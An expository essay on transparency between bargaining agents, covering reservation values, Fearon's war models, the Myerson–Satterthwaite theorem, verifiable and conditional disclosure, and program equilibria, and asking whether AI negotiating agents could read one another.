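# Transparency between bargaining agents, and whether AI systems could be opaque to one another

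## What one bargainer can know about another

In bargaining, two or more parties look for terms that each prefers to no agreement. They share an interest in reaching some deal but disagree about which one. The parties may be people, firms, states or AI agents, which are programs that negotiate on behalf of a person or organisation, called their principal.

Suppose a bicycle's owner will sell it for 60 or more, and a buyer will pay up to 100. Economists call these limits reservation values, the worst terms each party would accept rather than walk away. Any price between the two leaves both sides better off, and the difference of 40 is the gains from trade. The price determines how they split those gains. At 80, each side gains 20; at 95, the seller gains 35 and the buyer 5.

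Neither party knows the other's limit. Each limit is private information, something relevant to the bargain that one side knows and the other does not. Say the seller guesses from the buyer's expensive coat that he would pay 130, and holds out for 120. The buyer leaves, and the 40 is lost to both of them. This is a bargaining failure, an outcome that every party likes less than some agreement that was available. (The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* keeps the term for graver cases, in which each actor ends up much worse off than under a negotiated agreement.)

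A bargainer who is uncertain about its counterparty, the agent on the other side, has to weigh a more favourable demand against the risk of refusal, and sometimes the two sides' demands are incompatible. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) traces such bargaining failures to this trade-off and concludes that more capable AI may not remove them by default, because they come from incentives rather than a lack of skill. Better knowledge of the counterparty might remove them. A counterparty is transparent if others can fully tell its values, strength and plans, partly transparent if they can tell these better than chance, and opaque if they can do no better than chance.

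### What a bargainer may hide

An agent can be transparent in one respect and opaque in another, so it helps to consider four respects separately.

One thing a bargainer can know about another is what the other wants. This includes the other party's reservation value and everything else about how it ranks the possible deals, such as whether the buyer cares about delivery this week or would pay extra for the lights. If the seller knew that the buyer needed the bicycle by Friday and did not mind the colour, the two could find better terms as well as a price.

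A bargainer may also know how strong the other party is without a deal. A seller with a second bidder waiting, for example, can hold out for a higher price. Between states, the equivalent is military strength. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) repeats an example from the political scientist Robert Powell in which shared knowledge of that strength could spare both sides the losses of war. Two countries dispute a territory worth *d* to each. One would win a war with probability *p*, and each side would lose *c* by fighting. War is therefore worth *pd* − *c* to that country and (1 − *p*)*d* − *c* to its rival. If both accept the same figure for *p*, perhaps because they trust the same war simulator, they can award the territory by a lottery with those odds. The lottery is worth *pd* to the first country and (1 − *p*)*d* to its rival, so each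 is better off by *c* than it would be at war. If the territory is worth 100, the first country has a 70% chance of winning and each side would lose 10 by fighting, then war is worth 60 to the first country and 20 to its rival, while the lottery is worth 70 and 30.

The lottery settlement can still collapse, because whoever loses the draw gets nothing and could expect 60 or 20 by fighting instead. Both sides know each other's strength perfectly, but neither knows whether the other will abide by the result. A party's plans and commitments are therefore a separate unknown from its strength. Clifton calls this issue credibility, meaning whether one agent has reason to believe that another will do what it says it will do. A commitment binds a party's future conduct, and it is credible if the counterparty has reason to believe it. A party's beliefs about the other side also matter, since its plan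 depends on what it expects from them.

Game theorists usually study this unknown in the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in a row in early 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences to explain it to psychologists. Clifton sets the payoffs at 0, −1, −2 and −3; adding 3 to each and dividing by 3 puts them on a scale from 0 to 1 without changing the game.

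| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2/3 each | 0 for you, 1 for the other |
| **You defect** | 1 for you, 0 for the other | 1/3 each |

Defecting gives a player 1 instead of 2/3 if the other cooperates, and 1/3 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defection is better either way, so two players who reason like this get 1/3 each when they could have had 2/3 each. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. An arms race has the same structure, where building weapons is defection. Both countries would be better off disarmed, but neither wants to disarm while the other arms.

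In the prisoner's dilemma, the players know each other's payoffs completely, so private information about wants or strength can't explain why they defect. A reliable forecast of the other's move would not help either, since a player certain that the other will cooperate still does best by defecting. Reading the other player changes the game only if one player's choice can depend on what it reads, and both players know that it can.

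Finally, a counterparty may hide who it is and for whom it acts. An estate agent may bid on a plot for an unnamed client, and the price might well rise if the owner learned that the client already held the plots on either side. Hammond and colleagues point out that those who deploy a software agent might claim to run one kind of agent while running another. An agent that cheated could also return under a new name, unless something ties the two names together.

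### Who knows, and who knows that they know

Transparency can be one-sided. Suppose the bicycle's seller learns that the buyer would pay up to 100, while the buyer doesn't learn that the seller would accept 60. The seller asks for 99 and refuses to move. If the buyer thinks he won't get a better price, he accepts, and the seller gets 39 of the 40 in total gains from the sale. One-sided transparency can therefore prevent bargaining from failing and still be bad for the transparent party, which gives that party a good reason to stay opaque.

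Now suppose each secretly learns the other's limit. The buyer, knowing the seller would accept 60, offers 61 and assumes every protest is a bluff. The seller asks for 99 and assumes the same. Because neither knows that its own limit has been discovered, each is confident that the other will give in, and they can stay deadlocked for a long time.

The missing condition is what philosophers call common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates it with a class in which every student arrives knowing that the instructor will be late. This is mutual knowledge, but each student may think that nobody else knows. When one of them announces it aloud, the students learn nothing new about the instructor, but they learn that everyone knows, that everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. If the two limits in the bicycle sale were common knowledge, there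 would be no point in saying "I can't go above 70". The parties would still have to agree on how to divide the 40, which transparency alone does not settle.

### How a bargainer learns anything

Bargainers most commonly learn about each other from how each acts during the bargain. A buyer who offers 85 shows that his limit is at least 85, and a seller who doesn't call back for a week is probably in no hurry. People also read faces and voices. Clifton notes that AIs lack the signals that evolution gave humans, such as a credible show of anger, and lists this as one way AI could make credibility harder to achieve.

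The buyer can also state his limit, but the seller knows that a buyer with a limit of 100 has good reason to say 70. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk, because the speaker can make them without giving anything up and nobody can check them. Cheap talk also fails honest parties. Hammond and colleagues retell the economist George Akerlof's example of the used-car market, in which the seller of a sound car wants to reveal its condition and the buyer wants to know it. The buyer cannot take the seller's word, because the seller of a bad car would say the same thing, so a good car may go unsold.

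A past record is harder to fake because it has to be built through actual conduct. A trader who has kept two hundred agreements will probably keep the next. But the record is useless unless it can be firmly linked to the party now bargaining. Hammond and colleagues therefore want AI agents to have unique identifiers, so that reputation systems like those of online marketplaces could work for them. They add that a reputation can also serve bad ends, as when an agent becomes known for carrying out its threats.

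Software allows two further ways to learn about a bargainer that have no real equivalent among people. One is to inspect the agent's workings. Computational agents consist of code that another agent could, in theory, read before deciding how to treat them, though Hammond and colleagues say that mutual transparency of this kind "has yet to find practical applications". An agent that has another's code may also not understand it. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong in February 2023, compares AIs reading each other's source code to humans trying to coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans.

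The other channel is a test run, which is possible even with an agent whose internals nobody understands, because the agent can be run many times on different inputs. A bargainer with a copy of its counterparty could offer the copy 75, see how it responds, and then try 70. The human buyer can't be copied for this kind of rehearsal. The test is only as reliable as the copy, and the copy has to face something close to the real situation.

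Lastly, a party can use verifiable disclosure, which means revealing private information in a form the counterparty can check. For example, the seller of a sound car can hire an independent inspector, and a house buyer can show a letter from the bank. In the formal version used in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023), a party may reveal its exact situation, a range that includes it, or nothing, but it cannot disclose anything false.

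That doesn't solve the whole problem, as DiGiovanni and Clifton show with an example adapted from one by Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar. One country proposes a division of territory to a second without knowing whether the second's army is weak or strong. If the first country thinks strength unlikely enough, it offers little, and the second goes to war if it is strong. A strong country could prevent this by letting inspectors in, but they would also discover which of two places is its weak point. While the first country thinks the two places equally likely, it won't risk a sneak attack, because it would lose more by hitting the wrong place than it would gain by hitting the right one. Once it knows the place, attacking is worthwhile. The strong country therefore refuses inspections, and war follows even though full and honest disclosure was possible throughout. DiGiovanni and Clifton go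 on to study agents that can disclose information conditionally, and say that the transparency and commitment this requires are beyond current systems.

### What a language-model agent consists of

Most of these channels look different once we consider exactly what one bargainer can read in another. The AI agents that now negotiate in words run on language models, which are programs that continue the text they are given. Such an agent has four layers, made by different parties.

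| Layer | What it holds | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | The numbers that determine how the model responds to any text | The developer, through training; usually the same for every customer of that model |
| Instructions | The task, the price limit, the manner to adopt | The principal, in ordinary words |
| Conversation history | Every message so far | Both sides, as they bargain |
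| Surrounding software | Links to tools such as a payment service, stored notes, rules that can block an offer | Whoever built the agent |

An agent's price limit is usually in its instructions rather than its weights. Both sides of the bicycle sale might use the same model, with the seller's copy told not to accept less than 60 and the buyer's told not to pay more than 100. Each copy would then know the other's weights exactly, since they are the same as its own, but would learn nothing from them about the other's limit.

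Access to the same model may still help the seller's side a little. They could set up copies with limits of 80, 100 and 120 in their instructions, bargain with each, and see which behaves most like the buyer's agent. This might narrow their guess about the agent's limit, which would make the agent partly transparent. How well this works must depend on how much a model's behavior reveals about its limit and how closely the guessed instructions match the real ones.

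The four hidden matters are spread unevenly over the layers. The agent's preferences come mostly from its instructions, but also from training. For example, a model may tend to split the difference even though no principal asked it to. Its behavior depends on all four layers together, so a reader who has three of them can still predict it wrongly. The identity of its principal may appear in the instructions, in the software, or nowhere that a counterparty could look. The strength of its position depends largely on facts outside the agent, such as whether there is a second bidder for the bicycle, which the program may not have been told.

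The principal can also keep information from its own agent, so even a fully transparent agent may not reveal everything about the party behind it. A buyer willing to pay 100 might give its agent a limit of 90. A counterparty that read every layer of the agent without error would find 90 and be wrong about the most the buyer would pay.

In a 2019 talk in London, Jesse Clifton, then a doctoral student in statistics, started from the premise that AI systems are much more transparent to one another than humans are, because they can share information about their reward functions, the numerical goals that drive their actions. Others think the opposite could be true. Leskelä suggests in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that humans, who share an evolutionary history, could be much better at credibility and honesty than AIs that were trained separately and in very different ways.

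## Bargaining theory when values and strength are hidden

The importance of transparency between AI systems depends on how much bargainers lose without it. Economists have calculated this loss exactly for some simple cases in which each party does as well as it can with what it knows.

### A sale by sealed bids

A seller has one object, and a buyer might want it. The seller's reservation value is her cost, *c*, and the buyer's is his value, *v*. The two numbers are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each party knows these odds and its own number, but not the other's. Both write down a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, the object changes hands at the average of the two. Otherwise the seller keeps it.

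Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium of this game, which Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, report as follows:

- the buyer bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12
- the seller asks 2*c*/3 + 1/4

Neither party is honest. A buyer with a value of 0.9 bids about 0.68, and a seller with a cost of 0.1 asks about 0.32. (Buyers with values under 1/4 and sellers with costs over 3/4 never trade, so it makes no difference what they write.)

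The buyer's rule comes from weighing what he gains and loses by raising his bid, *b*, by a tiny amount. He wins a few sales he would otherwise have missed, each worth *v* − *b* to him. But because the price is the average of bid and ask, he also pays half the increase on every sale he would have made anyway. A seller who follows her rule spreads her asks evenly between 1/4 and 11/12, so the chance of a sale is proportional to *b* − 1/4. The gain and the cost balance where *v* − *b* = (*b* − 1/4)/2, and solving for *b* gives the buyer's rule. The seller's rule follows in the same way, so each rule is the best reply to the other.

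The buyer and seller could not sustain an agreement to be honest. If the seller set her asking price at her cost, the buyer's best bid *b* would satisfy *v* − *b* = *b*/2, so he would bid only two thirds of his value *v*.

Under the two rules, the bid reaches the ask only if 2*v*/3 + 1/12 is at least 2*c*/3 + 1/4, so the buyer's value must exceed the seller's cost by at least 1/4. If the value is 0.6 and the cost is 0.45, the buyer bids 0.483 and the seller asks 0.55. They don't trade, although any price between 0.45 and 0.6 would have benefited both.

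Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, puts the average gain from trade in this equilibrium at 9/64, against 1/6 if every worthwhile sale took place. The traders thus get 27/32, or about 84%, of the possible gains. They complete only 9 of every 16 worthwhile sales, but they lose a smaller share of the gains because the sales they miss are the ones with a small gap between value and cost.

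These figures are for one equilibrium, but Satterthwaite and Williams (1989) proved in *Bilateral trade with the sealed bid k-double auction* that the game can have many. They also proved that, for most beliefs the traders might hold about each other, every equilibrium yields smaller gains than a better procedure could. *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, a report on eight laboratory experiments, found that subjects came closest to the linear rules above.

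The outcome also depends on how each party expects the other to bid. Crawford replaces the equilibrium players with people who reason only one or two steps ahead. A trader who reasons one step ahead expects the other side to bid at random, which is too optimistic. Two such traders hold out for more than equilibrium players would, trade only when the gap is at least 1/2, and so capture half of the possible gains. A trader who reasons two steps ahead expects to meet a one-step trader, which is too pessimistic. Two of these traders concede more and trade whenever the gap is at least about 1/6. A pair with mistaken expectations about each other's bidding can therefore do better than a pair with accurate ones. Learning how a counterparty bids, without learning its limit, does not necessarily help the pair as a whole.

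### Why no procedure does better

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that, under the conditions below, no procedure can save all such sales. Their result covers sealed bids, several rounds of offers, and a mediator who hears both sides in confidence.

- Each party's limit can lie anywhere in some interval, with a positive probability density throughout it, and the two intervals overlap.
- The limits are independent of each other, and each party knows only its own.
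- Both parties are risk neutral, and each simply adds up money and the worth of the object.
- Each party, knowing its own limit, can stay out if it expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider puts money in.

Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more.

The revelation principle lets the proof cover every bargaining procedure at once. For any procedure and the strategies the parties would use in it, we can imagine a clerk who privately asks each party for its limit, works out what that party would have done in the original procedure, and imposes the result. A party could gain by lying to the clerk only if it could have gained by departing from its own strategy in the original procedure, and in equilibrium it could not. The clerk can therefore achieve any outcome that bargaining can, with the parties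 reporting honestly, so the proof only needs to show that no such clerk can succeed.

The clerk fails because he would have to pay out more than he collects. To keep the buyer honest, the clerk must stop him from lowering his price by understating his value. The clerk can do this by charging the lowest value that the buyer could have reported and still received the object, which is the seller's cost. By the same logic, the seller should receive the buyer's value. In the lost sale above, the buyer would pay 0.45 and the seller would collect 0.6, so the clerk would have to find the other 0.15. If the value and the cost are both uniform between 0 and 1, the average shortfall is 1/6, which equals the average total gain from trade, and Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other scheme of payments makes it smaller. A broker who wants a profit makes matters worse, because his best policy is to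 allow the sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/2.

Relaxing the theorem's conditions can make efficient trade possible. Suppose the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, with even odds in each case. A fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale, and nobody has a reason to lie. But Myerson and Satterthwaite add that the impossibility returns if there is even a slight probability density over all costs from 1 to 4 and all values from 0 to 3. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) drop the assumption that each party's utility is simply money plus the object's worth, and find that efficient trade is possible when private information does not affect the parties' preferences too strongly. Having more traders can also help, as Gresik and Satterthwaite (1989) found for some trading procedures in *The Rate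 at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency*.

The theorem also does not imply that the loss is large. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee 2007) showed that a buyer and seller with private information can still achieve at least half of the possible gains when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

The important assumption for transparency, which the list leaves implicit, is that nobody can check the limit a party reports. Because the clerk can't see the limits himself, he has to give the parties an incentive to report truthfully. If he could see them, he could set a price halfway between the two and lose no sales.

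### Hidden strength

The costs of war leave room for a settlement that both sides prefer, as in Powell's territorial dispute. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, works out the whole range of such settlements. If side A would win a prize worth 1 with probability *p*, both sides do better than war under any settlement that gives A more than *p* minus A's cost of fighting and less than *p* plus B's cost. The puzzle is why rational leaders would ever fail to agree on a settlement in this range.

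Optimism on both sides could hide it. Fearon imagines two states that dispute $100 and would each spend $20 on a war. If each is certain of winning, each thinks war is worth $80, and no division of $100 gives both of them that much. But Fearon, following the economist John Harsanyi, argues that rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate. Their disagreement must come from something that one side knows and the other does not, such as a war plan or the public's appetite for a long campaign. (Analysts with identical facts may still disagree because war is complicated. Fearon treats this as a limit on their reasoning, which more capable reasoners would presumably suffer from less.)

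The two sides could in principle pool what they know and find a settlement that both prefer to war. Cheap talk does not achieve this, because an irresolute state would make the same announcements as a resolute one. In Fearon's model, one state can announce anything it likes before the other makes its demand. As long as the other doesn't choose its demand at random, the risk of war is the same as it would be without the announcement. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German secretary of state had already discounted such warnings, writing that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

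A state can show its resolve more convincingly by doing something that a less resolute state would be afraid to do, such as mobilising its army. But mobilisation is convincing because it creates a real risk of war, so Fearon concludes that signals of this kind generally won't remove the danger and may even increase it.

A simple example similar to Fearon's model shows how a party can knowingly risk a fight. A and B dispute a prize worth 1, and a fight would reduce each party's payoff by 0.1. A wins with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.5 if it is weak. Only A knows which it is. B makes one offer, and A either accepts or fights.

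Fighting is worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 to a strong A and 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to a weak one, so B has two offers worth considering. If B offers 0.7, A accepts in either case and B keeps 0.3. If B offers 0.4, a weak A accepts and B keeps 0.6, but a strong A fights, which leaves B with 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. When B thinks A is strong with probability *q*, the low offer is worth 0.6(1 − *q*) + 0.1*q*, or 0.6 − 0.5*q*. This is more than the 0.3 B keeps from the high offer whenever *q* is below 0.6.

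At even odds, then, B makes the low offer knowing that it has a 50% chance of starting a fight that wastes 0.2. This is a rational choice for B because it raises B's own expected payoff, even though it lowers the pair's combined expected payoff.

Now suppose A lets inspectors in and B learns the truth. B offers 0.7 to a strong A and 0.4 to a weak A, and nobody fights. But a strong A gets only the 0.7 it would have got by fighting. B gets 0.3 instead of the 0.1 a fight would have left it, so B keeps all of the 0.2 saved by not fighting.

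| | Strong A gets | Weak A gets | B gets on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.5, strength hidden | 0.7, by fighting | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| *q* = 0.5, strength proved | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| *q* = 0.7, strength hidden | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| *q* = 0.7, strength proved | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.39 |

If B thinks A is 70% likely to be strong, B offers 0.7 anyway, so there is no fight to prevent. Proving how strong A is would then only move 0.3 from a weak A to B.

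### When the possibility of proof makes everyone disclose

A strong A gains nothing by admitting the inspectors, since it gets 0.7 either way. If the inspection leaves A even slightly worse off, A will refuse. In other settings, a party with good news profits from proving it, and the possibility of proof alone can then lead to full disclosure.

Suppose the values of used cars are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and every seller has an inspection report that she can show or withhold but not alter. If nobody showed a report, buyers would pay the average, 50, so sellers of cars worth more than 50 would show theirs. The remaining cars would be worth 25 on average, so sellers of cars worth more than 25 would show theirs too, and so on, until buyers took a missing report as a sign of the worst car on the market. Economists call this unravelling. DiGiovanni and Clifton trace it to two 1981 papers,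 one by Sanford Grossman and one by Paul Milgrom.

The argument holds only if every seller has the proof, buyers know she has it, and showing it is free. A seller must also always do better when buyers think more highly of her car, and what buyers learn must have no other consequences.

If some sellers have no report, buyers can't tell them from sellers with something to hide. Suppose half of sellers lack a report, regardless of their car's condition. The price of a car without a report then settles at about 41, and sellers who have a report on a car worth less than that don't show it. A cost of disclosure has a similar but milder effect. If all sellers have a report but showing it costs 10, those with cars worth less than 20 don't show it.

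Unravelling can also stop even when proof is free and available to everyone, if the evidence would expose a weakness. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of a country with a vulnerable site, which can be added to the numbers above. Suppose A has a weak point at one of two places, and B doesn't know which. If B strikes the right place, B gains 0.1 and A loses 0.2. If B strikes the wrong one, B loses 0.15. At even odds, a strike loses B 0.025 on average, so B strikes neither. Inspectors who measured A's strength would also discover the weak point. B would then offer a strong A 0.7 and strike as well, leaving A with 0.5. A strong A does better by refusing inspection and fighting, which gives it 0.7.

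Fearon's account of the 1904 war between Russia and Japan is similar in some ways. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew what a decade of reform had done for its own army, but Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it simply said so. Fearon adds that states in general conceal their capabilities when disclosure would make them vulnerable or spoil a first strike.

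An inspection that showed only A's strength would solve the case of the weak point, but evidence seldom contains only the fact its owner wants to prove. DiGiovanni and Clifton discuss conditions under which partial disclosure is enough and give examples in which those conditions fail.

### The cost of being the only readable party

In the bicycle sale, the party whose limit was known lost almost all of its gains. We can calculate the average loss using the sale where both limits are uniform between 0 and 1, but with the buyer making a single offer that the seller can only accept or reject. If he does not know her cost, an offer of *b* succeeds with probability *b* and leaves him *v* − *b*, where *v* is his value, so his best offer is *v*/2. On average, the buyer then gains 1/12 and the seller 1/24, and another 1/24 is lost because some sales that would benefit both of them fail.

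If the buyer can read the seller's cost, he offers exactly that, or slightly more, whenever his value is higher. Every worthwhile sale then goes through, the buyer's average gain doubles to 1/6, and the seller's gain falls to zero. Likewise, in Fearon's model, a state that knows everything about its opponent raises its demand to the most the opponent will accept.

How much it hurts a party to have its cost or value known depends on who makes the offers. If the seller names a price that the buyer can only accept or reject, his knowing her cost does her no harm, because he only compares the price with his own value. A party is harmed when it must respond to offers from someone who knows its cost or value.

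*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds that a party can be worse off for having evidence, even though it can always choose not to show it. This can happen when the other side would use the evidence to offer the party only the least it would accept. In the case of A and B at *q* = 0.7, B offers 0.7 to every A when proof is impossible. When proof is possible, B may come to treat silence as weakness and offer only 0.4 to an A that discloses nothing. A strong A then proves its strength and gets 0.7, while a weak A loses 0.3 without having disclosed anything. There is also an equilibrium in which nobody discloses and B still offers 0.7, so the theory does not settle which outcome to expect.

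A's difficulty is that it cannot control what B does with the information once B has it. Committing in advance to a policy of what to reveal would not help A much, because the same paper's main result is that voluntary disclosure without that commitment already allows virtually the same set of payoffs.

### Disclosure on binding conditions

DiGiovanni and Clifton give A that control. In their model each party submits a commitment device, which is a binding set of rules that can take the other parties' devices into account. The device decides whether to disclose its owner's private information and what its owner will do. The parties have a target in mind, an agreed action for every combination of private facts. Each device follows the same pattern:

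1. If the other devices are the ones that the agreement calls for, disclose everything to them and carry out the agreed action.
2. If one party has submitted a different device, disclose nothing to that party and punish it.

If A is equally likely to be strong or weak, the target could be that B offers 0.75 to a strong A and 0.45 to a weak one, and does not exploit the weak point. A's device admits the inspectors only if B's device binds B to these terms. Otherwise it keeps them out and fights. Under these terms B keeps 0.40 on average. B and both types of A do better than when A's strength was hidden, and a strong A, which previously got none of the saving, now gets a share.

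This depends on several assumptions. The parties must start with the same probabilities for one another's private facts. Disclosure must be verifiable. Each device must be able to respond to the others and must bind its owner. The parties also need a common source of random numbers, in case the agreement calls for a lottery.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under these conditions, an outcome can arise in equilibrium if it is feasible and gives each party, knowing its private information, at least as much as it could expect if the others tried to minimize its payoff. Some of these outcomes waste nothing. The economist Françoise Forges (2013) had studied conditional commitments without verifiable disclosure, where an outcome also had to leave nobody with a reason to lie. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem depends on that requirement. Verifiable disclosure removes it, so the buyer at 0.6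 and the seller at 0.45 could trade. They would, however, need a way to verify what an object is worth to someone. Inspectors can count an army's guns, but it is much less clear what they could examine to learn the most a human buyer would pay.

It matters that the devices disclose conditionally, because the punishment may work only while the offender does not know the punishers' private facts. A device that disclosed to everyone would also inform the offender and could leave the punisher open to exploitation.

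The theorem shows that efficient outcomes are possible, but not that the parties will reach one. Wasteful outcomes can also be equilibria. Even if the outcome is efficient, the parties may disagree about the offer. Offering a strong A 0.71 or 0.79 would satisfy the theorem as well as 0.75 does, but A prefers a higher offer and B a lower one.

Devices that recognise only an exact match are also fragile, because they would punish a counterparty who meant the same thing but wrote it differently. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore construct a program that runs the other side's program and checks whether it would disclose and keep to the agreement. Each program has a small probability ε of complying without checking, so that the two don't check each other for ever. A cheat can exploit this to gain at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, which is about 2% of that payoff when ε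 is 1%.

When agents can read each other's programs, a party that shows its code to prove what it will do may also reveal its private information before the other side has committed to anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest separating the code for strategy from the code that holds private information. Alternatively, the agents could send copies of themselves into a sealed environment, where the copies would read each other in full and report back only the resulting decisions. If a copy tried to send out anything that another agent's device had refused to disclose, the environment would delete its contents. A party would still have to show that the code it discloses is the code that governs its conduct, which DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge is an obstacle. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) raises the more basic objection that asking agents to reveal their source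 code may be impractical, and that their commitments may be incompatible.

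## Game theory of agents that can read each other's decisions

DiGiovanni and Clifton's devices work only if each party can tell what the other's device will do. This transparency is valuable even between parties who already know each other's preferences and strength. For example, players in the prisoner's dilemma can avoid mutual defection if they read each other's decisions well enough and respond to them.

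### Players who read each other imperfectly

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier worked out how well agents must read each other for conditional cooperation to be rational. He imagined a population whose members meet in pairs and play the prisoner's dilemma once. Defectors (Gauthier's "straightforward maximizers") defect against everyone. Conditional cooperators (his "constrained maximizers") cooperate with anyone they take to be another conditional cooperator and otherwise defect. He assumed that people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their disposition, but not with certainty.

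The comparison between the two dispositions depends on five quantities:

- *u*″ is each player's payoff from mutual cooperation, and *u*′ is each player's payoff from mutual defection. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 1, and the cooperator gets 0.
- *p* is the probability that two conditional cooperators who meet recognise each other and cooperate. If they don't, both defect.
- *q* is the probability that a conditional cooperator who meets a defector misjudges it and cooperates.
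- *r* is the share of conditional cooperators in the population.

Everyone can count on *u*′ from mutual defection, so it is easiest to start there and add the gains and losses. A conditional cooperator meets another with probability *r*, and they gain *u*″ − *u*′ each if they recognise each other. It meets a defector with probability 1 − *r*, and loses *u*′ if the defector fools it. Its average payoff is therefore

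*u*′ + *rp*(*u*″ − *u*′) − (1 − *r*)*qu*′.

A defector gains only when it fools a conditional cooperator, so its average payoff is

*u*′ + *rq*(1 − *u*′).

The first is larger than the second when

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*′)/(*u*″ − *u*′) + (1 − *r*)*u*′/(*r*(*u*″ − *u*′)).

The first term on the right compares what a defector gains by fooling someone with what two cooperators gain from each other. The second term accounts for the conditional cooperator's losses to defectors, which grow as defectors become more common.

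With the payoffs used so far, *u*′ is 1/3 and *u*″ is 2/3, and the condition simplifies to *p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/*r*. If half the population cooperates conditionally, *p*/*q* must exceed 3, meaning that two conditional cooperators must recognise each other more than three times as often as a defector fools one. At *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.2, both dispositions earn 0.4 on average, and any improvement in how well the agents read each other favours conditional cooperation.

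The required ratio rises to 5 when a quarter of the population cooperates conditionally and to 11 when a tenth does, and it stays above 2 even when almost everyone does. So reading others slightly better than chance is not enough. Gauthier missed this in an earlier essay, where he argued that conditional cooperators do better simply because they have some chance of reaching an agreement and defectors have none.

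Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, extends the model to include accidental exploitation, as when one conditional cooperator recognises another and cooperates, but the other misjudges it and defects. With the payoffs above, such accidents help conditional cooperators as a group, because the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0, an average of 1/2, which is more than the 1/3 each would get if both defected.

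Franssen's more damaging objection is that Gauthier's reasoning works only for a single person who enters a population of simple rule-followers. The newcomer can take *r* as given and choose the better disposition. But if the others are also choosing rationally, *r* depends on what they choose, and Gauthier has to explain why so many of them would be conditional cooperators.

If everyone is fully transparent, *p* is 1 and *q* is 0, so conditional cooperators do better at any *r* above zero. Philosophers have disputed even this case. Sobel (2020), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, examines two opposing arguments that Gauthier considers about which disposition is better for transparent agents. Gauthier rejects the one that favours defectors and accepts the other. The answer depends on whether a player's disposition affects how others treat it. A defector does better if others would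 behave the same way regardless, but meets only defection if they respond to the disposition they read.

Gauthier's account doesn't explain how two conditional cooperators recognise each other. Each cooperates if the other is disposed to cooperate with it, and the other's disposition depends on the first player's. Computer scientists and game theorists have found several ways to resolve this circularity by modelling the players as programs.

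### Programs that cooperate with exact copies

In a program game, each player submits a program that may read the other's program before acting. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by switching programs while the other player's program stays the same. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this concept in 2004. The concept meets Franssen's objection in one respect, because both players now choose, and each choice has to be a best reply to the other.

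Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, illustrate the idea with two AI-managed charitable funds, each with $10,000 to give away. Each fund values a dollar spent on fighting global warming at 2 units, whichever fund gives it, and a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3 units. If both give to the climate, each gets 40,000 units, and if both clean their own streets, each gets 30,000. If one cleans its streets while the other gives to the climate, the first gets 50,000 and the second gets 20,000. This is the same prisoner's dilemma as before, on a different scale.

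Suppose donors have insisted on publishing the code. Each fund could submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both submit this program, the texts match and both funds give to the climate. If one fund switches to any other program, the other fund's program defects, so the fund that switched can get at most 30,000. Neither fund gains by switching, so the pair of programs is a program equilibrium.

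This program is as fragile as DiGiovanni and Clifton's exact-match devices, since one extra space in either text makes both funds defect. The funds would have to agree on the exact text beforehand, and Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that this may be impossible if each fund's AI needs code specific to that fund's causes.

An agent that knew it faced its own copy might cooperate without any matching rule, reasoning that the copy will make the same choice. Evidential decision theory supports this reasoning, because an agent's cooperation is good evidence that its copy will cooperate. Causal decision theory rejects it, because one agent's choice does not cause the other's. Conitzer and Oesterheld avoid this dispute by asking which program each principal should submit, since submitting a different program does cause the copy-matching program to defect. The drawback is that their theory describes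 what rational designers would do, but does not explain how an agent could learn or reason its way to cooperation.

### Programs that look for a proof

Mihály Bárász and colleagues (2014) proposed a program that responds to what the other program does, regardless of how that program is written. It searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit it, because it cooperates only when the other program will too.

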